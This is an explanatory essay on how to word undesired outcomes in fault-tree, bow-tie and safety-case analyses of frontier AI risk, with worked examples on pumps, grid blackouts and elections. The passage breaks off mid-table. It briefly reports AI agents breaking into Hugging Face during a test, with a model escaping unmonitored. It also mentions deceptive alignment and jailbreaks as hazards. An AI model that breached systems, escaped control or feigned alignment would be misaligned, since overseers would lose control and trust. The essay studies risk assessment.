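# Defining undesired outcomes in catastrophic-risk analysis of frontier AI

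## What a top event is and what a risk analysis does with it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that developers build on them. Some researchers, companies and regulators fear that these systems could contribute to very large harm, and they have begun to borrow methods from safety engineering, which developed around missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Safety engineers often begin by writing down an outcome that must not happen, then work backwards through whatever could cause it. They call this outcome the top event because it is at the top of the diagram they draw.

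The top event of a risk analysis needs careful wording. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide written for NASA, reports that a surprising number of analyses went wrong because the analyst defined the wrong event and never checked it with the people who had to act on the result. With frontier AI the problem starts earlier, because the outcomes people usually name ("catastrophe", "loss of control", "an AI-enabled attack") are so loosely defined that two analysts could trace the causes of different things under the same heading.

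### Risk, hazard, event and harm

Most engineers take their definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, on their account, is to ask three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, how bad are the consequences?

Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario (a chain of events that ends in damage), p is its probability and x is the amount of damage. The risk is the set of triplets, one for every scenario on the list. Analysts still work this way. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) cites the 1981 paper for the rule that a quantitative analysis computes both the probability and the consequences of each scenario.

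Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death give the same product, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. They preferred a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. To draw it, the analyst orders the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Catastrophic-risk analysis is concerned with the far end of this curve, which an average hides.

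They also pointed out that a "scenario" on such a list is a category. "Pipe break" covers many kinds and sizes of break, each causing slightly different damage. A top event is also a category, and someone has to decide what it includes.

A hazard is a source of danger, and harm is the damage that people, property or institutions suffer. A hazard can exist without hurting anybody. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to AI and defines risk modelling as the combination of two tasks, laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm and estimating how likely and how harmful each path is.

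Suppose an AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water pumps. That capability is the hazard. If an attacker uses the model to shut down a town's pumps, the shutdown is an event. If a hospital then runs out of water and patients die, their deaths are the harm. The developer may catch the attacker before the attack, or the water company may restart the pumps by hand before anyone suffers, so a hazard doesn't always lead to an event or an event to harm. A test of the model's hacking skill therefore measures only the hazard. Touzet and colleagues find that most public attempts to estimate AI risk go no further than such tests. They argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

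### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from a top event to combinations of causes, one small step at a time. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a tap that produces no water. The immediate cause is that either something has blocked the tap or no water is reaching it, not that a main has burst down the road. The analyst writes down those two possibilities, asks what could immediately cause each, and continues until the causes are basic enough to estimate, usually at the level where good failure data exist. In the standard method, every event either happens or does not, so the tree cannot represent a partial failure.

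Two kinds of gate join the events. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to produce the upper one. For example, a valve may be shut because of a hardware fault, a human error, or a test in progress. Under an AND gate, all the lower events must happen. For example, a spacecraft with two fuel cells and a battery loses power only if both fuel cells and the battery fail.

The analyst can read the minimal cut sets off the finished tree. A cut set is any collection of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if none of those events can be left out. A minimal cut set with only one event is a weak point, because that event alone can cause the top event.

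*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives formulas for the probabilities at a fault tree's AND and OR gates. The probability of "A and B" is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A has happened. The probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability that both happen, because the sum counts that case twice.

### A worked example

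Take a pumping station with two pumps, either of which can supply the whole town. The supply fails if both pumps are out of action or if the station loses power. At any given moment each pump has a 0.01 chance of being out of action, and there is a 0.001 chance that the power is off. (By Jahanian's formula for repairable parts, 0.01 is roughly right for a pump that breaks down once in a thousand running hours and takes ten hours to mend.) In symbols:

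supply fails = (pump A out AND pump B out) OR power lost

There are two minimal cut sets, {pump A out, pump B out} and {power lost}. The first has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and the second has a probability of 0.001, so the top event has a probability of about 0.0011. Subtracting the overlap gives 0.0010999, but analysts usually skip this correction. The sum of the cut sets' probabilities is never lower than the true figure, and for rare events it is only slightly higher.

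The result is mainly useful for deciding where to spend money. Pumps with half the failure probability would cut the total by about 7%, to 0.001025, while halving the chance of a power cut would cut it by about 45%, to 0.0006.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the pumps fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Two pumps made in the same factory and maintained by the same crew may well fail for the same reason. Stamatelatos and colleagues show how much this matters with the design of a container for bringing samples back to Earth. The designers may accept at most a one-in-ten-million chance that the sealing fails. If three seals each fail once in a thousand times, and do so independently, all three fail together once in a billion times, which is well within the limit. If a tenth of each seal's failures come from a cause that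 all three share, they fail together about once in ten thousand times, which is a thousand times the limit. Similarly, if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, the pumping station has a third cut set with a probability of 0.001, and the total nearly doubles to 0.0021. A developer who stacks three filters against dangerous requests to an AI model has the same problem if one trick of wording gets past them all.

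Now let the top event be "supply fails for over an hour", with the hour running from the same moment. The station is the same, but the tree has to change. Losing power is no longer enough on its own, because the power must also not be restored in time. The pump branch needs a new event too, a repair that takes too long. Suppose the crew fails to get either pump running within the hour in 80% of cases, while only 5% of power cuts last that long. If we keep the original assumption of independence and ignore a few rarer combinations of events, the two trees compare as follows.

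| Top event | Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Supply fails | Both pumps out | 0.0001 |
| | Power lost | 0.001 |
| | *Total* | *0.0011* |
| Supply fails for over an hour | Both pumps out, neither repaired within the hour | 0.00008 |
| | Power lost, not restored within the hour | 0.00005 |
| | *Total* | *0.00013* |

The probability has dropped to about an eighth of what it was, as one might expect of a narrower event. More awkwardly, the main source of risk has also changed. The power supply accounted for about nine tenths of the risk under the first wording, but the pumps account for most of it under the second. A manager who cares about long outages but commissioned the first tree would spend money on the power supply instead of the pumps.

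Engineers therefore write durations and other criteria into the top event. In one of Stamatelatos and colleagues' examples, a cooling system succeeds if two of its three pumps start and run for twelve hours, and the top event is the failure to meet that criterion. They expect a new top event to need a new tree, even when the hardware is identical. For a crewed launcher, "loss of vehicle", "loss of crew" and "loss of mission" are separate analyses. Each tree contains only the faults that contribute to its own top event, and of those only the ones the analyst thought realistic, so no single tree models everything that can go wrong with a system.

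### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs the other way, starting from one event and branching forwards, usually according to whether each safeguard works. For example, a tree could start with the loss of power at the pumping station (probability 0.001). If the power comes back within the hour, the town has had a short interruption. If it does not (0.05), the next branch is whether the hospital's own tank lasts until the water returns. If the tank runs dry one time in ten, the probability of a hospital without water by this route is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1, or five in a million. Each figure after the first is conditional on the branches before it.

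Large studies use the two kinds of tree together. An event tree lays out the sequences, and where a branch depends on something complicated, such as the failure of a whole safety system, analysts use a fault tree to estimate its probability. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a full analysis of a system like the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees. They recommend reasoning in both directions, because working backwards keeps the analysis focused on the outcome that matters and working forwards reveals outcomes that nobody had thought to put at the top of a tree.

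A bow-tie diagram places an event in the middle, with its causes to the left and its consequences to the right. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend the technique to AI developers because it draws attention to controls, with preventive ones on the left and reactive ones on the right. Whether a control is preventive or reactive depends on which event the analyst chooses. If the event is "an attacker using an AI model stops the town's pumps", the developer's monitoring and the water company's passwords go on the left, and manual operation and bottled water go on the right. If the event is instead "patients die for lack of water", manual operation becomes a preventive control and moves to the left.

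### From missiles and reactors to AI

Jahanian dates fault tree analysis to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. NASA was slower to adopt numerical risk analysis. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back that NASA avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

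The nuclear industry did the most to establish the method. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. In 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault tree handbook*, which became the standard text on fault trees and which the NASA guide later updated.

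Regulation has since given AI companies a reason to take an interest. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code spells out how they can show that they comply. Providers of models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for its most serious category, have the most duties. Those that sign the code commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and to modelling and estimating the risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcing them.

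Signatories to the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that the Code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling and that the field has no agreement on it. A company could meet the Code's request for risk modelling with fault trees, networks of conditional probabilities or structured expert judgement, but it would still have to state what outcome it was modelling.

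Stamatelatos and colleagues defend analysing failure rather than success on the ground that people can agree about failure. People may disagree about whether a new aircraft is a success, but if it crashes there is little to argue about. A reactor has a known list of parts, a defined job and an operating range, so its engineers can say in advance which states count as failure. Jackson and colleagues regard this as the condition that made the older methods work in the nuclear and aerospace industries, and they conclude that frontier AI does not meet it. A general-purpose model has no single job. People use it in settings its developer never saw and for purposes its developer never considered, and its output can be wrong without looking wrong. It also has no comparable list of parts. Touzet and colleagues note that developers fit a model to data rather than assemble it from components they understand,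 so they have no complete blueprint of its internal logic through which to trace a failure.

Older industries also had this problem to some degree. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method but added that a risk analysis of any alternative to building reactors would have the same gap. The gap is probably much wider for AI. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees on their own are too simple to give deep insight into catastrophic AI risk, because the causes include economic, political and social forces and their interactions as well as faulty components. They don't rule out variations on both techniques. But even a modified tree needs a top event, and the analyst of a general-purpose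 model has to choose it without the fixed function and known failure states that guided reactor engineers.

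## When an event is too general and when it is too specific

The standard advice on how broad to make a top event comes from a few lines in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook*, by William Vesely and three co-authors. If the event is too general, the analysis becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the analyst doesn't see enough of the system. The handbook adds that the analyst should weigh the time and money a fault tree takes against the damage the event would do.

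They give examples rather than a formula. One is a car that doesn't start when the driver turns the key, and another is an airliner crash that kills several hundred people. For the loss of a submerged submarine, they suggest separating enemy attack from routine operation. The examples range from a nuisance to a disaster, but most specify when or under what conditions the failure happens.

### What fails, and when

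Vesely and colleagues require the analyst to state precisely, in every box of a fault tree, what the fault is and when it occurs. They expect these statements to be long, and tell analysts to draw a bigger box rather than leave out part of the idea. Stamatelatos and colleagues keep the rule in NASA's guide and illustrate it with a drawbridge. Opening for a ship is normal operation, but opening at the wrong time because the attendant ordered it is a fault, even though no part of the bridge has broken.

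An event defined only by what an AI model produces is often too general, because the same output can be helpful or harmful. Code that breaks into a server helps the owner who hired someone to test it, but harms the owner if a thief uses it. "The model writes working attack code" describes both cases until the analyst adds the circumstances, for example that the person asking has no permission from the server's owner.

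Stamatelatos and colleagues also want the analyst to specify the system's starting state, the design version and the time period. Specifying the version matters for AI because developers often replace the model behind a product, and an estimate for one version may not hold for the next. They suggest that an analyst who is unsure of the top event write several candidates and assess how well each fits the problem.

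A small change in an event's wording can change which systems an analysis covers. Stewart (1981), in *Interim Reliability Evaluation Program Browns Ferry Team Fault Tree Guide*, written for analysts of a nuclear plant, gives the example "insufficient coolant flow through the reactor core when the reactor is generating heat". The fault tree for this event has to cover every system that delivers coolant, both normal and emergency. If the event is "insufficient emergency coolant flow when normal flow is lost", the tree covers only the auxiliary systems. Either event can be the right choice, but the narrower one assumes that normal flow has been lost, so its tree can't show how that loss happens.

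Stewart accepts a word like "insufficient" in most cases. Where a plant has spare pumps, however, he wants the analyst to write something like "less than two-pump flow" instead, because the logic of the tree depends on that number. In a plant with three pumps, flow drops below the two-pump level when any two fail, but below the one-pump level only when all three fail. He also rules out "maybe" statements, because the tree can only represent events as true or false.

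### Words that hide a cause or a judgement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that models a system as loops of control and feedback, has more detailed rules for wording. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), John Thomas has analysts first list losses, meaning damage to anything stakeholders value, and then the hazards that could lead to them. He uses "hazard" more narrowly than most AI researchers do, to mean a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard even if the wind blows it away from people.

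Thomas tells analysts not to name individual components or specific causes, such as "brake failure" or "human error", in either list. Analysts who write a cause into a hazard tend to overlook less obvious causes later. A well-formed hazard names the system and the condition to prevent, and refers back to the losses that condition could produce. In one of his examples, aircraft in flight come closer together than the minimum separation standards allow. That wording covers pilot error, a faulty instrument and a bad instruction from the ground without mentioning them.

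He also bans words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental". "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular, because the list of hazards is meant to define what "unsafe" means. A hazard also cannot be a state that the system needs to be in to do its work. This rules out "aircraft in flight", which could lead to a crash but is not something anyone wants to prevent.

Typical statements about AI risk break these rules. The wordings below are invented, but they resemble ones in common use.

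| Draft wording | Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) leads to mass deaths | It names one cause and leaves out stolen models and careless staff | Attackers use the model in an attack that kills more than a stated number of people |
| An AI agent behaves unsafely | It is circular | An AI agent deletes data on a system that its user had no right to change |
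| The model can find flaws in software | The model needs this ability for legitimate work | The model finds flaws for someone who is attacking a system without its owner's permission |

Thomas also keeps causes out of the definition of an event because analysts who look only for technical failures can miss cases in which nothing malfunctions. He mentions controlled flight into terrain, where a crew flies an aircraft that is still under control into the ground. An AI model that competently helps a criminal is a similar case, because the model has not malfunctioned.

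If analysts have more than about seven to ten hazards, he advises them to merge some into more abstract ones and divide them again later if necessary. This helps when the events on a list are too narrow, but not much when an event is too broad to begin with.

### Why a general event produces a shapeless tree

An analyst who starts from a very general event can fill several levels of the tree before reaching a single cause, because they first have to sort the event into kinds. They do this with OR gates, and Vesely and his co-authors point out that the events under an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the event above it, not causes of it. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" is a more specific description of "the valve is closed."

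The kinds of failure that a general event covers may also have little in common. Stamatelatos and colleagues list three possible top events for a doorbell: it doesn't ring when someone pushes the button, it rings when nobody has pushed it, or it doesn't stop ringing. A flat battery causes the first and prevents the other two, so a single tree for "the doorbell malfunctions" would be confusing about the battery's effect.

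A top event is too specific if it names the route to the harm. Its probability is then only a lower bound on the probability of the harm, which could also come about in other ways. Such an event is appealing because the analyst can lay out the steps in order, join them with AND gates and perhaps find data for each. The resulting tree looks complete because it includes every step of that route, even though it omits the other routes.

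### One blackout at three widths

Suppose an analyst is worried that criminals or a hostile state will use AI to attack the electricity grid. The top event could be any of these:

1. AI causes a cyber catastrophe.
2. An AI-assisted attack cuts power to over a million people for over three days.
3. An attacker uses AI to find an unknown flaw in the grid's control software and, by exploiting it, cuts power to over a million people for over three days.

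Under the first wording, the analyst would draw an OR gate and list catastrophes beneath it, such as a long blackout, frozen bank payments, hospitals without patient records, and contaminated drinking water. The wording doesn't determine where the list ends. An analyst who lists five kinds of catastrophe and gives each a probability of 0.01 a year will report a total of about 0.05, while one who lists ten at the same probability will report about 0.10, even if they agree about every kind they both listed. The branches also call for different safeguards, such as spare transformers for the grid and copies of account records for banks. Perhaps the only cause they all share is a capable model in the wrong hands, which the top event already more or less included.

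The list is much shorter with the second wording. The example assumes four ways into the grid, and the analyst assigns each attack to exactly one of them. It also assumes at most one such blackout a year, so that the probabilities add. All the figures are made up.

| How the attackers cause the blackout | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| They exploit an unknown flaw in the control software | 0.004 |
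| They steal staff passwords with AI-written messages | 0.006 |
| They tamper with a supplier's software update | 0.003 |
| They hijack car chargers and home batteries to unbalance the grid | 0.007 |
| *Total* | *0.020* |

The third wording covers only the first row, so even a flawless tree would account for only 0.004 of the 0.020 total, a fifth of the risk. If a regulator tolerated no more than 0.01 a year, the grid would pass under the third wording even though its risk under the second is twice the limit.

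The narrow event can also distort decisions about which safeguards to buy. Suppose half of the blackouts these attacks cause last over three days, and the grid company can afford only one of two projects. Better checks on the control software would halve the number of attacks that succeed that way. A stock of spare transformers would speed up repairs after any attack, so only a quarter of the blackouts would last that long.

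| | Probability of the narrow event (3) | Probability of the broader event (2) |
|---|---|---|
| No new project | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Better software checks | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Spare transformers | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The transformers prevent five times as much of the risk as the other project, because slow repair is a cause that all four routes share. The tree for the broader event shows this. The narrow tree alone would make the projects look equally good, and a tree for "cyber catastrophe" would make the difference hard to notice because it would appear in only one of many branches.

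Attackers also adapt, unlike pumps and valves. Suppose the company closed the software route completely, and half of the attackers who would have succeeded that way then found another way in. The probability of a long blackout would fall only from 0.020 to 0.018. But the probability of the narrow event would fall to zero, so an analyst who had written that one route into the top event would record a complete success.

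The narrow tree can still be useful. The firm that makes the control software can act on only one of the four routes, so the third wording may be exactly right for its engineers. The tree's result is misleading when someone reports it as the risk that AI poses to the grid.

Even the second wording breaks one of Thomas's rules, because "AI-assisted" names a cause. If the analyst applied the rule strictly, the event would be "over a million people lose power for over three days", and storms and equipment faults could well make up most of the tree. An analyst studying the risk from AI in particular probably has to keep AI in the wording and do the extra work of deciding what counts as assistance.

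### The clarity test

People can understand an event differently even when it is neither too general nor too specific. Decision analysts check for this with the clarity test. An event passes if someone who knew every fact could say whether it had happened without asking further questions. Ronald Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test is meant to ensure that analysts know what they are talking about, whatever they go on to say about it.

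The imaginary judge in this test knows everything that happens but refuses to guess what the analyst meant. A Stanford teaching slide called *Clarity Test* summarizes the requirement as "knowable in principle" and lists some example variables. One is whether the temperature is below 100°F, which passes easily once someone has specified the place and time. Another is whether a computer user's personality is "dominant" or "submissive", which needs a rule for telling the two apart before it can pass.

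The qualification "in principle" means that an attack nobody ever detects can still pass the test, because the judge would know about it. The test concerns what the words mean, not whether investigators could find out the answer.

Vagueness is different from breadth, although the two often occur together, so an analyst can often make an event clearer without making it much narrower. "AI causes a cyber catastrophe" is both broad and vague. "Over a million people lose power for over three days, for any reason" is much clearer, although it is broader than the attack scenarios in one respect because it includes outages caused by storms. "A sophisticated attack on one substation causes serious disruption" is narrow but vague, because anyone judging whether it had happened would have to ask what "sophisticated" and "serious" meant.

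The second blackout wording is still slightly ambiguous. The judge couldn't tell whether a million people must be without power at the same moment or whether two waves of half a million would count. It is also unclear whether the same people must be affected for the full three days, and whether an hour of restored power restarts the three-day count. "At least one million people are without mains electricity for the same unbroken 72 hours" would resolve these ambiguities. The judge would still have to decide how much help from AI makes an attack "AI-assisted".

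### An election that AI "destabilizes"

A harder case is Touzet and colleagues' example, "AI-enabled disinformation campaign successfully destabilizes a democratic election". Most readers will feel they understand it. We can test whether the wording would work in an analysis by applying it to a hypothetical case. Two weeks before a national vote, accounts run from abroad post several hundred fake recordings of a candidate. Human actors made the recordings, but the organisers used an AI model to translate the captions. Turnout is two percentage points lower than at the last election. The losing party disputes the result for three weeks and then concedes.

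The judge in the clarity test knows all of this, and even how each citizen would have voted without the recordings, but still can't say whether the event happened. Translated captions may or may not make a campaign "AI-enabled". "Destabilizes" could refer to the lower turnout, the three-week dispute, or only to something worse, such as violence. "Successfully" adds nothing if it only means that the election was unstable. If it refers to the organisers' aims, the answer could depend on whether they wanted to change the result or earn money from advertising. The wording also doesn't specify a period or a list of countries.

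A version that passes the test much more easily might be:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a court or electoral authority in an EU member state annuls the result of a national election and, in its published decision, cites as one reason a coordinated campaign that used AI-generated text, audio, images or video.

Two people who read the court's decision would probably agree on whether the event had happened. An analyst can also start to trace its causes. Someone has to run the campaign, the authorities have to discover it and link it to AI, and a court has to consider it serious enough to annul the vote.

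But the new wording leaves out most of what made the original event frightening. It doesn't cover a campaign that changes the winner without being discovered, one that leads to riots while the result stands, or one that persuades millions of people that voting is pointless. It also excludes countries outside the European Union. Yet it covers a case that doesn't belong, since a court could annul an election over a campaign that hardly anyone saw. Better detection would make the event more likely, although it might well make elections safer.

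Another version is "a candidate takes office who would have lost without the AI-generated material". This is closer to the original worry, and it passes the clarity test because the all-knowing judge would know how people would have voted without that material. But in a close election, nobody else could establish how they would have voted. The analyst has to choose between an event that people can verify and one that captures more of the danger, or use several events together. The annulment is a reasonable choice for a forecast that someone will later need to score, but a poor one for deciding how much a country should spend on protecting its elections.

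### Top claims in safety cases

The same difficulty arises in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Its top claim is that the undesired event will not happen, or that its probability is below some limit. If the top event in a fault tree is "the attack causes a long blackout", the top claim in a safety case might be "the model will not be used in an attack that causes a long blackout".

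A developer that claims a broad event will not happen has to rule out every way it could happen. A claim that a narrow event will not happen is much easier to defend, but it reassures people about much less. A developer that writes its own safety case therefore has a reason to prefer a narrow top-level claim, and a reader who sees a thorough argument may not notice how little it covers.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases with those in older industries. They describe an influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, who treat any catastrophic harm as relevant and define it by its severity, in billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A developer can use this definition to judge how bad an unacceptable outcome is, but not to decide which events to examine. Feakins et al. conclude that it is currently unclear which hazardous events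 a developer should identify in a frontier AI system, and they count the choice of top-level goal among the field's open problems.

Feakins and colleagues use goal misspecification to illustrate the confusion over when a hazard becomes a hazardous event. Goal misspecification happens when developers train a system towards a goal that differs from the one they intended. Engineers already recognise it as a hazard, but Feakins and colleagues ask when it becomes a hazardous event and who should decide. It might become one only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, or as soon as someone could reasonably foresee deaths, or only if the system is superintelligent and scheming.

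Their own sample safety case has the same problem. Its top-level goal, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", rests on controlling two hazardous events: "CBRN capabilities", meaning the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. Even if a developer controlled both perfectly, a criminal could still use the model to black out a city, so the goal wouldn't follow. By their own definitions, a capability is also a hazard, not a hazardous event. They offer the case only as a basic illustration, and a real one would have more branches, but nobody could tell when it had enough without a definition of "catastrophic impact".

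Feakins and colleagues also quote the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" from an earlier safety case template. They object that the template connects the claim directly to evidence, without an argument to explain why the evidence supports it. The wording is also a problem, because no set of tests can show that there is "no risk", and the judge in the clarity test would have to ask to whom an attack must be "novel". A claim that a developer could defend would be much weaker and would name the version of the model, the period, the kind of attack, the damage and a maximum probability.

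### Whether precision is false comfort

A sceptic could object that defining events so carefully is misplaced when people know so little about the risks. If an event has an exact population and an exact number of hours, readers may assume that its probability is equally exact. On this view, "0.020 a year" for a carefully defined blackout is a guess that readers could mistake for a measurement. Touzet and colleagues explain why knowledge of AI risk is poor. There is no blueprint of a model's internal logic, there is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Behaviour in the laboratory is also an uncertain guide to behaviour elsewhere.

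Safety engineers have seen paperwork take the place of analysis before. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn of "mistaking form for substance" when people fill in standard worksheets instead of thinking about the system. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety." They also mention Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence.

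These are good reasons to distrust precise probabilities, but weaker reasons to accept vague events. An analyst can define an event exactly and still say only that its probability is between 0.001 and 0.1. If the event is vague, even a range that wide is hard to interpret. Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of "a cyber catastrophe" at 1%, 5% and 40%. Asking them about a carefully defined blackout instead can show why they disagree. If their answers are all close to 2%, they mostly disagreed about what "catastrophe" meant. If their answers are still far apart, they disagree about the facts, and more evidence might help.

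Touzet and colleagues find that what researchers quantify in published work on AI risk depends more on what they can measure than on which risks matter most. Requiring clear wording could make this worse. A blackout is easier to define than a slow loss of trust in elections, so analysts may list events like blackouts and leave out outcomes that are harder to define. When they can't define a serious outcome well, it is better to keep a rough version on the list, labelled as rough, than to drop it.

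Poor knowledge is also a strong reason not to name the route in the top event. The third blackout wording requires the analyst to know how the attackers will get in, and people tend to get that sort of thing wrong about a new technology. The second wording describes the harm more exactly than "cyber catastrophe" but leaves the route open, so an analyst who learns of a fifth way into the grid can add a branch without changing the top event.

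How exact the wording must be depends on the decision it supports. Thomas treats the list of hazards as provisional and expects later steps to change it, and Stewart accepts the word "insufficient" until the number of pumps affects the logic. An analyst could apply the same standard to the blackout. If spare transformers are the best purchase whether the limit is two days or three, a rough limit is enough. If the best purchase depends on which limit is used, the people who commissioned the analysis need to decide which they mean.

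## Where between capability and harm to place the event

An analyst who worries about AI-assisted blackouts can put the blackout itself at the top of the tree, or choose an earlier event, such as attackers taking over the grid's control room, or a later one, such as people dying in unheated homes. Earlier events are easier to test for and leave more time to respond. Later events are closer to what people fear, but their probability depends on much more than the AI model.

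### Five places on one chain

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists sources of risk, potential events, controls and consequences as separate things that a risk assessment should identify. For the attack on the town's water pumps, this gives a chain with at least five places where an analyst could put the top event.

| Place | Example | Evidence the analyst needs | Who can still act |
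|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can find and exploit flaws in pump software | Tests of the model | The developer, by changing the training or withholding the model |
| Use | A criminal asks the model to attack the town's pumps | Usage records, intelligence about criminals | The developer, by closing the account, and the police |
| Failed safeguard | The developer's filters and the water company's passwords don't stop the attack | Results from testers who try to get past them | The water company, by cutting off remote access |
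| Critical state | The criminal controls the pumps | Past incidents at water companies, emergency drills | The water company, by running the pumps by hand |
| Harm | Hospital patients die | Deaths in past water failures, estimates of how long hospitals can cope | Hospitals and emergency services, by preventing further deaths |

A developer can use its own laboratory to gather most of the evidence for the first place, but it has much less of the evidence for the others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. Probably no single organisation has everything it needs to make an estimate for the later events in the table.

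Events closer to harm also need a longer period of analysis. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit a company's yearly business cycle, but they note that a group could take several years to develop a biological weapon. An analysis that covered only the first year after a model's release would leave out deaths from such a weapon, even if the model had made it possible.

The order in the table can change. A thief who steals a model gets past the developer's filters before using it, and an AI agent may carry out an attack that no person asked for. The chain can also start before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped.

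Some regulators set thresholds even earlier, on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the total before training begins. But computation is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use computation only to pick out models that need a closer look.

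### How older industries chose

The harm people fear from a nuclear reactor is death from radiation, but analysts often put core damage at the top of the fault tree. Core damage means the fuel has overheated badly enough to start breaking down. Jackson and colleagues use it as their example of a top event. Many studies also estimate the probability of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away.

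Both are surrogate events, which analysts use in place of the final harm because they happen earlier and are easier to assess. Engineers can estimate the probability of core damage from what they know about pumps, valves and operators. To estimate deaths, they would also have to predict the wind, the evacuation and how many people would develop cancer decades later. Analysts who use a surrogate also count accidents that nearly killed people. At Three Mile Island much of the core melted, but the containment building kept in almost all of the radioactive material, so an analyst who counted only deaths would learn little from the accident.

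Regulators still set limits in terms of deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. US regulators use safety goals to set general requirements for nuclear plants. Engineers can then work on valves and cooling systems, while the regulator checks whether the requirements keep the risk to the public low enough.

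Aviation also sets a limit on an event that comes before any deaths. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US limit for "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" is one in a billion per flight-hour. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, a failure condition exactly at that limit would occur about once in twenty years. The manufacturer doesn't have to predict how many passengers will be on board or whether the aircraft will come down in a city. But the limit doesn't cover controlled flight into terrain, because nothing on board has failed, so aviation needs other rules to prevent those crashes.

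Guidance on bow-tie diagrams usually puts the central event at the moment when people lose control of the hazard. (In AI, "loss of control" has a more specific and more disputed meaning.) For a tank of petrol, the central event is the leak rather than the explosion. After a leak, workers can still shut off engines and clear the area, so the diagram has useful controls on both sides. If the explosion were the central event, the right-hand side would have little besides firefighting and first aid.

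In each case the engineers found a bottleneck that most routes to the harm go through. A reactor accident can hardly kill anyone in the next town unless it damages the core, although a fire in the spent fuel pool might. Nobody has yet shown that the routes from an AI model to mass harm share a similar bottleneck.

### When a surrogate is good enough

Let S be the surrogate and H the harm. The probability of the harm is

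P(H) = P(S) × P(H|S) + P(not S) × P(H|not S)

The probability of a harm H can be written in terms of a surrogate event S as P(H) = P(S)P(H|S) + P(not S)P(H|not S). P(H|S) is the probability of the harm if the surrogate happens, and P(H|not S) is its probability if the surrogate doesn't happen. The first term is the risk that the harm happens with the surrogate, and the second is the risk that it happens without the surrogate. An analysis of S covers only the first term, so S is a good surrogate only if the second is small compared with the first.

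For example, let S be "criminals obtain an AI model that can carry out a whole attack on a water company by itself", and let H be "an AI-assisted attack on a water company kills at least ten people", both within the next year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P(S) is 0.01, P(H|S) is 0.2 and P(H|not S) is 0.003. The last probability covers attacks that criminals plan themselves, using a weaker model for parts of the work.

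| | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
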